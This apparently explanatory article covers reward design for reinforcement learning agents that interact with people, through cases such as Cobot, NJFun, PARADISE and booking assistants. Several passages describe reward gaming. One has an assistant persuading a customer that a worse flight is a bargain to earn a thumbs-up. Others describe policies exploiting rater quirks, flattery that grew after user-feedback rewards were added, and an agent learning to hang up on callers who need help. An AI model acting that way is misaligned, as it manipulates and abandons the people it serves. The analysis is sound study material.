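# Designing Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning When the Environment Contains People

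## People as the environment of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, observes the result and receives a number, the reward, that it learns to increase. The agent tries actions without being shown the right one, and training makes those that led to high reward more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games, robots and industrial control, where the agent acts on a board or a motor. Developers now also apply it to agents that act on people, such as chatbot users, callers to a booking line or patients who receive prompts from a health app. This makes the reward harder to design, because the person who reacts to the agent often also judges how well it did.

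### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and faces a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By that rule, a robot's environment includes its own motors and anyone it talks to.

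The process consists of four things, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R \rangle$: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function and a reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the agent's goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

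This is the total reward over $H$ steps, averaged over everything that might happen while the agent follows $\pi$. The average (written $\mathbb{E}$, for expectation) is needed because the same policy can lead to different events each time.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on booking flights by conversation. The task gives the model a document with the airline's rules and thirteen software tools for reading and changing a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model, called a user simulator, plays the customer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scores agents on 50 cases of this task. Suppose instead that the customer is real and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. She holds a basic economy ticket and asks to change it. The airline's rules forbid this, so the assistant has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

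| Symbol | Meaning | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| $s_t$ | State: the situation at step $t$ | The reservations database, plus the customer: who she is, what she wants, how far the conversation has got |
| $a_t$ | Action: what the agent does at step $t$ | A tool call, such as cancelling a reservation, or a message to the customer |
| $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ | Transition function: the probability of each next state $s'$, given the state and the action | What the database does with the tool call; what the customer thinks and writes after the message |
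| $R(s, a, s')$ | Reward function: the number that follows a step | 0 during the conversation; at the end, 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down |
| $\pi(a \mid s)$ | Policy: the learned rule that says what to do in each situation | For instance, how likely the assistant is to ask about travel dates before it searches |
| $H$ | Horizon: how many steps ahead training counts reward | All the steps up to the customer's goodbye |

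One complete interaction, here from greeting to goodbye, is an episode. The next customer starts a new one.

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of the τ-bench task, describes how the two halves of the state behave differently. A tool call has a fixed result, so the same cancellation on the same database always gives the same new database. A message to the customer has a random result because she may answer in many ways. She also reveals what she wants bit by bit, so the assistant has to act on what she has said so far. Researchers call a problem with this kind of hidden state a partially observable Markov decision process.

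A Markov model assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This is easy to arrange for a reservations database, but a customer's state would have to include the refund the airline refused her last year and how long she has been awake. No designer can record all of that, so the model is an approximation when the environment includes a person.

Many systems also give later rewards less weight. The textbook multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^{k-1}$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a thumbs-up ten steps away gets a weight of $0.9^9$, about 0.39. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so a question about travel dates, which earns no reward itself, has no value in training however much it helps later.

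### Three roles for one person

A person can have three roles in a decision process $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R \rangle$. She can respond to the agent's actions, which makes her part of $\mathcal{T}$. She can be the source of the reward, which makes her part of $R$. She can also be the one whose interests are at stake, but no symbol represents this role, so the designer has to build those interests into the reward.

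In the booking example, one customer answers the assistant's questions, gives the rating, and has to take the flight. Different people can hold these three roles. When an office manager books for a colleague, the manager talks to the assistant and rates it, but the colleague has to take the flight. Yao and colleagues replace the customer's rating with an automatic check. Their reward is 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts, and 0 otherwise.

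Where the roles coincide, changing the person can change the reward. Suppose the customer wants a direct flight for under $300 and the assistant has found only a $380 flight with a stopover. The assistant might find a better flight by searching further, which improves the database half of the state, or it might persuade the customer that $380 is a bargain. She may press thumbs-up in either case, and the formula counts both the same. The designer can't simply forbid the assistant to change her mind, because truthfully telling her that the rules don't allow a change to her ticket also changes what she expects and what she will accept. As Carroll and colleagues point out, how users' preferences change is part of the environment's dynamics, which a reward-maximising system has to model, at least implicitly.

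The textbook requires the reward to be computed outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, because the reward defines the task. This condition does not prevent the problem. A customer technically meets it, since the assistant cannot choose her rating for her, but the assistant can still make a thumbs-up more likely, and it learns to do so.

In a board game, a person can be part of the agent's environment without determining its reward. For chess, the textbook gives the natural reward as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. A clever move may lure a human opponent into a blunder, but the score comes from the rules, and no sequence of moves changes what counts as checkmate. Designers can simply write down the right reward for chess, though they can still choose a wrong one. According to the textbook, an agent rewarded for capturing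 pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

No rule of that sort determines when a customer has been well served. The designer therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity such as a thumbs-up that stands in for what the designer wants. One of the textbook's examples contains such a proxy. A robot that collects empty soda cans might get a negative reward when somebody yells at it. The robot could improve its score by bumping into fewer things, or by collecting cans only where nobody is around to yell.

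### Reward models, paid raters and users

Training can require rewards for far more behaviour than people have time to judge. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements or reactions to predict the reward for new behaviour. For example, a person might compare two answers and pick the better one. After many such comparisons, the reward model can take the person's place and score answers that nobody has looked at. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as the environment for the language model's further training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes set-ups in which language models supply the policy, the transition function and the reward function. No person takes part in this training loop, so people influence it only through what the models learned from them earlier.

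The judgements behind a reward model can come from paid raters, and training on them is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shows how much organisation this takes. The company hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Another group from the same vendors, whom the company had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. A paid rater fills just one of the three roles, because the rater is a source of reward but does not hold the conversation and has no personal stake in the outcome. The policy therefore cannot win over the rater during a conversation,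 but the reward is still not safe, because the policy can learn what raters as a group tend to like. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit the quirks of the labelling process, and that checking a model with the same pool of raters would not reveal this.

Paid raters apply the developer's written standard on behalf of others, whereas users judge by whatever matters to them at that moment. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines the objections and corrections that people make unprompted while chatting with a model. One user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. This helps the model answer that user, but it would be wrong to learn that everyone who asks for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one. A language model that sorted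 the cases judged that 47.9% held a lesson for everyone who asks the same question, and a human checker accepted 86.1% of a sample of its verdicts. Feedback of this kind helped models revise their answers. A large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% and 26%. These resolution rates are rough because, on real conversations, the automatic check of whether a problem was resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators.

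Developers can also combine both sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, from May 2025, reports that an update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### Cobot

Taking reward directly from users was difficult long before chatbots of this kind existed. In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe an agent that learned from many people at once in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where users type what they say and do. Cobot operated mostly in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people.

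Every few minutes the agent chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, remark on the state of the room ("It sure is quiet"), or introduce two users who had not yet interacted in its presence. Four other actions started a topic, either by announcing that the agent wanted to discuss sports or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or politics section of the *Boston Globe*. The last two started a "roll call", a local word game in which users echo a phrase they agree with.

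Any user could respond to Cobot with the commands "reward" and "punish". Cobot also took implicit feedback, meaning behaviour it read as approval or disapproval without asking for a rating. A hug counted as a weaker reward than the explicit command, and a spank as a weaker punishment. Cobot credited all feedback to the last action its learning program had chosen. This caused errors, because Cobot also answered users' questions using older code that did not learn. A user who rewarded a good answer unknowingly rewarded an earlier action, such as a roll call.

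Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. The users filled all three roles at once, since they reacted to Cobot, scored it and had to tolerate its presence in their living room.

Isbell and colleagues name conflict between reward sources as one of the main problems. They had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. This kept the learning problem small and stopped a few eager trainers from deciding everything. The precaution was sensible because one user, "User M", accounted for 594 of the 3,171 events. User M loved roll calls, and the policy learned for M chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.11 under random choice among nine actions. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls when M entered the room and shifted back when M left.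 User O, however, disliked repeated roll calls. With both in the room, the mixture gives some weight to each, but the designers chose that compromise, because the rewards don't determine whose wishes should prevail.

Users were also inconsistent. The same user might reward an action one day and not the next, and tastes changed as people got bored. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, when successful learning should have raised it. The researchers suggest two reasons: users came to find popular features irritating once the novelty wore off, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback because they saw no need to keep praising behaviour that already suited them.

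The evidence for boredom is mostly the researchers' own experience of LambdaMOO. The evidence for satisfied silence comes from two dedicated trainers, M and User S, who gave less and less feedback even though Cobot learned their preferences well. Two people are a small sample, but the total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell, which is more consistent with people falling silent than with people growing angry. A reward of zero in the Living Room could come from a contented user or from one who had stopped reading, and the learning algorithm could not tell them apart, whereas in chess a zero before the end means only that the game is still going.

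Most users gave Cobot little to learn from. It received roughly one feedback event for every 20 actions, and 218 of the 254 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer in five months. For the great majority of users, the learned policy was close to choosing among the nine actions at random.

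## Why learning from real people is costly

An agent that learns from people needs a person for every episode, and people are slow, cost money and remember earlier episodes. A program that learns chess, by contrast, can play against a copy of itself as often as the hardware allows.

### Where the costs come from

Conversations with paid participants are expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers $20 an hour to work on maths problems and documents with nine language models. The 909 conversations averaged more than 20 minutes and cost about $10,000, or $11 each. Training can use far more conversations than that. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small dialogue model on batches of 8,192 samples. If each sample were a conversation at $11, a single batch would cost about $90,000. They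 used a simulated user instead, which is much cheaper. *AMemGym* (2026), a test of chatbots' memory over long conversations, reports that its simulated user costs $0.02 to $0.17 per test case, depending on the model used.

Conversations also become less useful as training goes on. Many methods need on-policy data, meaning interactions that the current version of the agent produced. Each update changes the agent's behavior a little, so it needs new conversations.

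A company that already has users doesn't have to pay them, but some will have a worse experience, because an agent can find out which of two actions works better only by trying both. The booking assistant might learn to ask for confirmation before it cancels a ticket, but only after cancelling a few tickets that customers wanted to keep. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem. Experiments that randomly assign users to a language model disrupt their experience by overriding their own choice, so the experiments stay small.

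Users rarely tell an agent what they think of its responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers. The 372 users in the sample pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of Meta's chatbot messages receive a heart reaction. Developers can ask for ratings where the agent is least certain, but each request interrupts the user.

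Feedback can also arrive long after the action that earned it. A thumbs-up at the end of a ten-turn conversation doesn't show which turn deserved it, so the agent needs many conversations to work that out. Retention takes much longer to measure. Han and colleagues count users as retained if they are still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, so an agent that learned from this signal would wait more than a week for each reward.

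Another difficulty is that an interaction with a real person can't be restarted from the same state. Wang and colleagues' training method makes 32 attempts at each starting request and favours those that score above the group's average. A program can reset a simulated user before each attempt, but a customer remembers the first one. Asking 32 different customers is a poor substitute because customers differ. In Dou and colleagues' study, 34 pairs of workers happened to discuss the same maths problem with the same model. In 85.3% of these pairs the two people rated the interaction differently, and in 35.3% only one of them reached the right answer. Some of this variation comes from the model, whose replies also vary.

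Users also change during training. Regular users get bored, as Cobot's probably did, or become more skilled, and newcomers replace those who leave. Dou and colleagues note that human evaluations from different rounds are not directly comparable, because researchers struggle to keep a consistent pool of participants. If ratings drop, the cause may be the agent's new behaviour or a new mix of users.

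### NJFun

NJFun, a telephone system from AT&T Labs, learned a lot from few conversations. It told callers about things to do in New Jersey, and it needed an activity, a town and a time of day to search its database. Speech recognition was poor in 2000, and when one caller asked for a historic site, the system asked whether the caller wanted to go to a zoo.

Singh, Kearns and colleagues (2000), in *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*, had the system learn two kinds of decision. It could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one that named the item it wanted. After each answer it could confirm what it had understood or move on. The researchers wrote all the prompts themselves and fixed every decision that had an obvious answer. A longer account, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000), *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*,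 gives the procedure in detail:

1. The researchers reduced the state of a call to seven variables, such as which item the system was asking about, how confident the speech recogniser was and how often the system had already asked. This left 62 states. In 42 of them the system had a choice of two sensible actions, so there were $2^{42}$ possible policies, about 4.4 trillion.
2. They asked 54 AT&T employees to phone the system and complete six tasks each, for example finding a winery near Lambertville that is open in the morning. Wherever there was a choice, the system picked at random. A few people skipped tasks, which left 311 dialogues.
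3. Each dialogue earned a reward of +1 if the system searched for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise.
4. From these dialogues they fitted a model of how callers respond.
5. They computed the best policy for that model and tested it on 21 other employees, who completed 124 dialogues.

The model in the fourth step comes from counting. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the system took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of times this led to state $s'$, the estimated transition probability is

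$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}$$

The value of an action is then the reward it earns immediately plus the value of the best action in whatever state comes next, averaged over the possible next states:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The researchers set $\gamma$ to 1, so a reward at the end of the call counted in full. A computer solves this equation by repeatedly updating the values until they stop changing. The policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

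This approach needs few dialogues because it evaluates individual actions rather than whole policies. There were 84 combinations of state and action to compare, and each call passed through several. In the opening state, the system used a narrow greeting 155 times and an open one 156 times. Only eight states, all near the end of a call, came up fewer than ten times. Under the learned policy, the system started with an open question, became more restrictive when it had to ask again, and confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low.

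Task completion rose from 52% to 63% (the longer paper rounds the same result to 64%). The researchers also compared the two groups on seven other measures, which they had not trained the system to improve:

| Measure | Range | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion, the reward in training | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Partial completion | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
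| Recognition accuracy | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict: bad, so-so or good | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place" | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "Knew what I could say" | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood me" | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "Would use it regularly" | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. For the main result it is 0.059, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The p-values for partial completion and recognition accuracy fall below the threshold, but both are variants of the main measure, so they add little independent support. NJFun probably became better at completing tasks, but the callers' own ratings did not change significantly on any of the five questions.

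The gain also depended on callers' experience with the system. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on each caller's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers made this split after noticing that the effect varied by task, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. The policy may have suited practised callers better than new ones because most of the training calls came from people who had already used the system twice.

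The fitted model predicted an average reward of 0.534 for the chosen policy, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks, but callers in the test completed 64%. Some of this gap may be chance, but when a policy is chosen from trillions for its high estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations needed in each group to tell two success rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, apart:

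$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. For NJFun's completion rates this gives

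$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.52 \times 0.48 + 0.63 \times 0.37)}{0.11^2} \approx 310$$

NJFun had 311 dialogues in one group but only 124 in the other, so it had little more than an even chance of detecting a difference of this size. The true chance is lower, because the formula assumes independent dialogues and each caller made up to six. Someone who speaks unclearly on the first call will probably do so on the next. If results from the same caller had a correlation of 0.1, the number of dialogues needed per group would rise by half, from about 310 to about 470. At Dou and colleagues' price of $11 per conversation, comparing just two policies with 310 conversations each would cost about $6,800.

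Rare reactions need much larger samples. Suppose users react to 0.1% of messages and a new policy raises this by a tenth, to 0.11%:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.0011 \times 0.9989)}{0.0001^2} \approx 1.6 \text{ million}$$

Han and colleagues could test on this scale, with at least a million prompts for each version of Meta's chatbot. A service that handles 10,000 messages a day would need about eleven months to fill both groups, and its users might change in the meantime. Detecting an improvement half as large would require roughly four times the sample.

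### Learning from logged data

Many organisations already hold thousands of recorded conversations. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on these logs without any new interaction. It costs little and exposes nobody to an untested policy, but the logs may not include the actions the new policy would take.

NJFun's training dialogues were unusually useful for judging policies that had never been run, because the system had picked between two actions at random in every state where it had a choice. For each policy, Singh and colleagues kept only the dialogues in which every random choice matched the policy, and averaged their rewards. Each choice between two actions halves the number of matches, so after five choices about 10 of the 311 dialogues remain. Five common hand-designed policies matched between 5 and 15 dialogues each. The learned policy did better than four of them at or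 near the 5% significance level, but it did not clearly beat the fifth, which always asked open questions and always confirmed ($p = 0.30$).

The general version of this method gives each logged conversation a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The method gives more weight to conversations that the new policy would be more likely to produce. It fails if the old policy never took an action that the new one favours. If the booking assistant has never offered a voucher, for example, no logged conversation shows how customers respond to one, so there is nothing to weight more heavily. NJFun's counting formula fails in the same way, since an untried action has $N(s,a) = 0$, which makes the estimate 0/0.

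Estimates can be imprecise even when the logs include the actions being evaluated. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs to compare ways of deciding when a health coach should call software tools. Always using tools had an estimated value of 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), and never using them had an estimated value of 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and averages can hide differences between users. Always using tools sharply lowered estimated satisfaction in one low-literacy group and raised it in one high-literacy group.

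Users' own choices can also bias a log. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates that model highly. The model's logged ratings are then higher than they would be if everyone had to use it.

Lemon, Georgila and Henderson, in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, showed early on that a policy learned from logs can work with real people. They learned it from conversations with several flight-booking systems and transferred it to a tourist guide by matching the questions, so that asking for a destination became asking for a type of food. In 180 dialogues with 18 users, people believed they had completed 81.8% of tasks with the learned policy, against 67.6% with a hand-written one. The hand-written policy was a harder baseline to beat than NJFun's, which chose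 at random. The learned policy benefited from skipping questions that were causing trouble, which did little harm because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants.

### Why untried actions look good

A policy that writes its own sentences has far more options than a tourist guide. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots that chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Their log held 14,232 pairs of user message and reply, collected over several months from more than 40 chatbots, so it lacked almost every possible sentence.

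A neural network still assigns a value to actions that are missing from its training data, by generalising from similar ones. The $\max$ in the equation for $Q$ favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten possible replies are all worth 0.5, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.81, and the policy will choose that reply. An agent that can interact with people would try the reply, find that it is worth less than estimated, and correct the estimate. Offline, the error stays, and training spreads it to earlier steps, whose values depend on it. As Jaques and colleagues explain, the policy drifts towards the actions it has the least data on.

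Jaques and colleagues based their rewards mostly on users' behaviour, including positive sentiment, longer conversations and typed laughter, and also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions. With ordinary offline learning, the chatbot asked a question every turn and wrote as many words as it could, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?" They then added a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the language model they had started with. The best version with the penalty scored 14.67 out of 35 on the sum of five ratings, compared with 11.91 for ordinary offline learning. However, users rated its conversation quality no higher than that of the starting model, which had had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit of the penalty was largely that it prevented damage. Training on users' explicit votes worked less well than training on sentiment, because people voted too rarely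 even when instructed to.

### Offline learning for dialogue since 2025

Newer methods avoid some of this by staying close to what the log supports. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes training a model to imitate logged conversations, with more weight on those that earned more reward. This makes good logged behaviour more common but does not reinforce behaviour missing from the log, so the log's quality is critical. The log used in the paper was simulated. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) applies offline learning to tutoring software that chooses how difficult the next exercise should be. The researchers estimated from the log how the old system had made its choices, then used these estimates to evaluate new policies without students or a simulator.

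Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, took a policy from logs to a live service. Their starting point was 2,000 conversations in which pharmacists questioned patients about their symptoms. At each turn, a language model read the rest of the conversation and listed the important facts that the pharmacist went on to learn. A new question then scored $R_a = 1$ if it aimed precisely at one of these facts, 0.5 if it was relevant but less precise and 0 if it was irrelevant. The policy also had to decide whether to continue or stop, with $R_s = 1$ if this matched the pharmacist's decision and 0 if not. Apart from a term for format and length, the reward was

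$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a)$$

A good question at the wrong time therefore earned no reward. In tests on held-out conversations, the smaller of two models raised its share of precise questions from 13% to 41% and recognised when to stop in 93% of cases, up from 16%.

This method can score a question that no pharmacist asked in those words, because it checks what information the question is meant to get and does not need the patient's answer. But it cannot reward a question about a fact that the pharmacists never sought. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits the experts' habits, such as finishing in three to five turns, and suggest penalizing conversations in which the model never asks about something critical like allergies.

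The developers then trained a larger model on more than 100 times as much data and ran it for four weeks in an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. The model collected complete information in 93% of conversations, and people bought something 1.87 times as often as in a parallel service staffed by humans. The experiment's control group used the previous model, and the comparison with human staff relied on historical data, so differences between the services or their customers may explain part of the increase. A purchase also doesn't show that the medicine was the right one. Offline learning can now produce a working product in a narrow field with plenty of expert conversations, but the developers still needed live users to find out how well it worked. They also still send difficult live cases to human experts and retrain the model as users' behaviour changes.

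### Choosing between people, logs and simulations

Feedback from real people is accurate but expensive to collect. Logs and simulated people cost less, but logs are incomplete and simulated people may react wrongly. Developers often use one source to make up for the weaknesses of another. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training on a large log of real chats. No open dataset showed real people working through complex reasoning problems with a model, so the researchers also simulated users who point out errors in solutions to maths problems.

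Wang and colleagues calculated how much an inaccurate simulation can matter. Let $\delta_i$ measure how far the simulated user's response at turn $i$ differs from a real one's, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward per turn. The difference between a policy's total reward with real and with simulated people is then at most

$$R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Early errors count more because they affect every later turn. If the error is $\delta$ at each turn, the resulting error is at most $15\,R_{\max}\delta$ over five turns and $55\,R_{\max}\delta$ over ten. An upper bound of the same form applies to logs when the new policy differs slightly from the old one at every turn. Actual errors may be much smaller than these bounds.

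In the experiments, neither fixed logs nor a basic simulated user gave better results on both tasks. On maths tutoring, a policy trained on logs reached 85.0% accuracy, and one trained with the basic simulator reached 89.3%. On document editing, the score for similarity to the target text was 33.8 with logs and 26.1 with the basic simulator, which was below the untrained model's 32.2. Training the simulator on example conversations first gave the best results on both tasks, 91.5% and 34.6. But those examples came from a larger language model, so the experiments do not show how well any of these policies would do with people.

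Jin and Syrgkanis show how a small amount of data that is hard to collect can correct a large amount that is easy to collect. They combine a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a program that reruns each model on stored requests. The program generates the answers each model would have given, and the people in the experiment provide unbiased judgements of such answers. Under their assumptions, these two sources are enough to compare the models fairly, and the log only makes the comparison more precise. The result holds for single answers, but in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on what the model just wrote, and rerunning a model on stored requests cannot produce that message.

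## Rewards based on whether the task was done

A designer who doesn't trust users' ratings can reward the agent for completing the task instead. NJFun was rewarded this way, but a successful call of fifteen turns earned as much as one of five, so the reward didn't encourage shorter calls.

### Success minus turns

The standard reward for task dialogue adds a small charge for every turn. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used it to train a telephone service that recommends restaurants in Cambridge, England:

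$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N$$

$N$ is the number of turns, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the call succeeds and 0 if it fails. An eight-turn call earns 12 if it succeeds and −8 if it fails.

One extra turn therefore lowers the expected reward as much as a drop of five percentage points in the chance of success. Suppose the speech recogniser returns "expensive, in the south". Asking the caller to confirm this takes one turn, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than five points. It probably does so on a noisy line but not on a clear one.

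The same arithmetic can count against callers who need a lot of help. If $n$ more turns give a chance $p$ of success, continuing is worth $20p - n$. For a caller whom the recogniser keeps mishearing, ten more turns might give only a 20% chance of success, and continuing is then worth

$$0.2 \times 20 - 10 = -6$$

Ending the call immediately incurs no further penalty, so an agent that can hang up learns to do so. This raises the average reward, so a designer who watches only that average won't notice the problem. With 50 points for success instead of 20, the same ten turns would break even. The designer who chooses this number is deciding how long the agent should keep trying with difficult callers.

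Discounting also favours short calls, because early success is worth more than late success. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no penalty per turn, a 20% chance of earning 20 points on the tenth turn is worth $4 \times 0.9^9$, or about 1.55. The agent never gains by giving up, but a hopeless call carries no penalty either, so the agent has no reason to let the caller go.

### Estimating the weights from users

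The 20 points for success and the penalty of 1 point per turn are the designer's guesses. In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed estimating such weights from what users say about the system. They describe two systems that give train times. Agent A asks the caller to confirm each item separately, and the example call takes 23 utterances. Agent B includes what it has understood in its next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?"), and its call takes 10. Earlier researchers had found that A succeeded more often and that its calls were about twice as long, but they could not tell which difference mattered more.

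PARADISE first measures task success by comparing the information exchanged in each call, such as the departure city and time, with the correct answers for the caller's assigned task. It then corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P(E)$ the share expected by chance. In Walker and colleagues' invented data, A matches 79.5% of the time and B 59%, with 7.9% expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. The researchers also measure costs $c_i$, such as the number of utterances or the time taken, and ask users how satisfied they were. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction:

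$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The function $\mathcal{N}$ rescales every measure to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that seconds can be compared with utterances. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to TOOT, a real train-information system. Speech recognition quality contributed most, task success had a weight of 0.33, and elapsed time had a weight of −0.14. By these weights, making calls one standard deviation longer is worthwhile if it raises task success by at least 0.42 standard deviations.

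According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), the fitted model can predict users' ratings but cannot distinguish between groups of users. A commuter in a hurry and a first-time caller therefore get the same weights. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, warn that the results also depend on which measures go into the regression and how researchers normalise them. Su and colleagues add that task completion is rarely known for real users, and cite earlier doubts about whether the model is theoretically valid.

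Some later systems have used PARADISE's fitted function as a reward, but a regression only shows what accompanied satisfaction in past calls, which may not be what caused it. If noisy lines both lengthen calls and annoy callers, elapsed time gets a negative weight even if callers don't mind long calls. An agent trained on that weight would hurry everyone, including callers on clear lines, without making them happier. PARADISE is therefore safer for comparing existing systems than as a target for training.

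### Asking users only when the answer is uncertain

People can also disagree about whether a call succeeded. When researchers pay people to test a system, they usually assign each tester a task, so a program can check whether the system supplied everything the task required. Passing this check is objective success, and the tester's own verdict is subjective success. In Su and colleagues' example, the tester has to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address, but asks only for the number, gets it and says goodbye. The call fails the objective check because the tester never got the address, but the tester reports that it succeeded.

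Both measures have weaknesses. The objective check penalises the system when a tester forgets part of the task, and it can't be used with real callers, because nobody has written down what they want. Paid testers sometimes give careless verdicts, and real callers often don't want to stay on the line to give one. An earlier remedy was to train only on calls where the two measures agreed, but this wastes data and still requires an assigned task.

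Su and colleagues instead trained a reward model on users' verdicts at the same time as the policy. After each call, the system goes through these steps:

1. A neural network condenses the call into a list $d$ of 64 numbers, however long the call was. The researchers had trained this network on 8,565 recorded calls without using any ratings.
2. The reward model compares $d$ with the calls that users have already rated and estimates the chance that this one succeeded.
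3. If the estimate is between 15% and 85%, the system asks, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer determines the reward and becomes a new example for the reward model.
4. If the estimate is outside that range, the system doesn't ask and uses the reward model's own verdict.

The reward model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar cases and also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. It measures the similarity of two calls as

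$$k(d, d') = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d - d' \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

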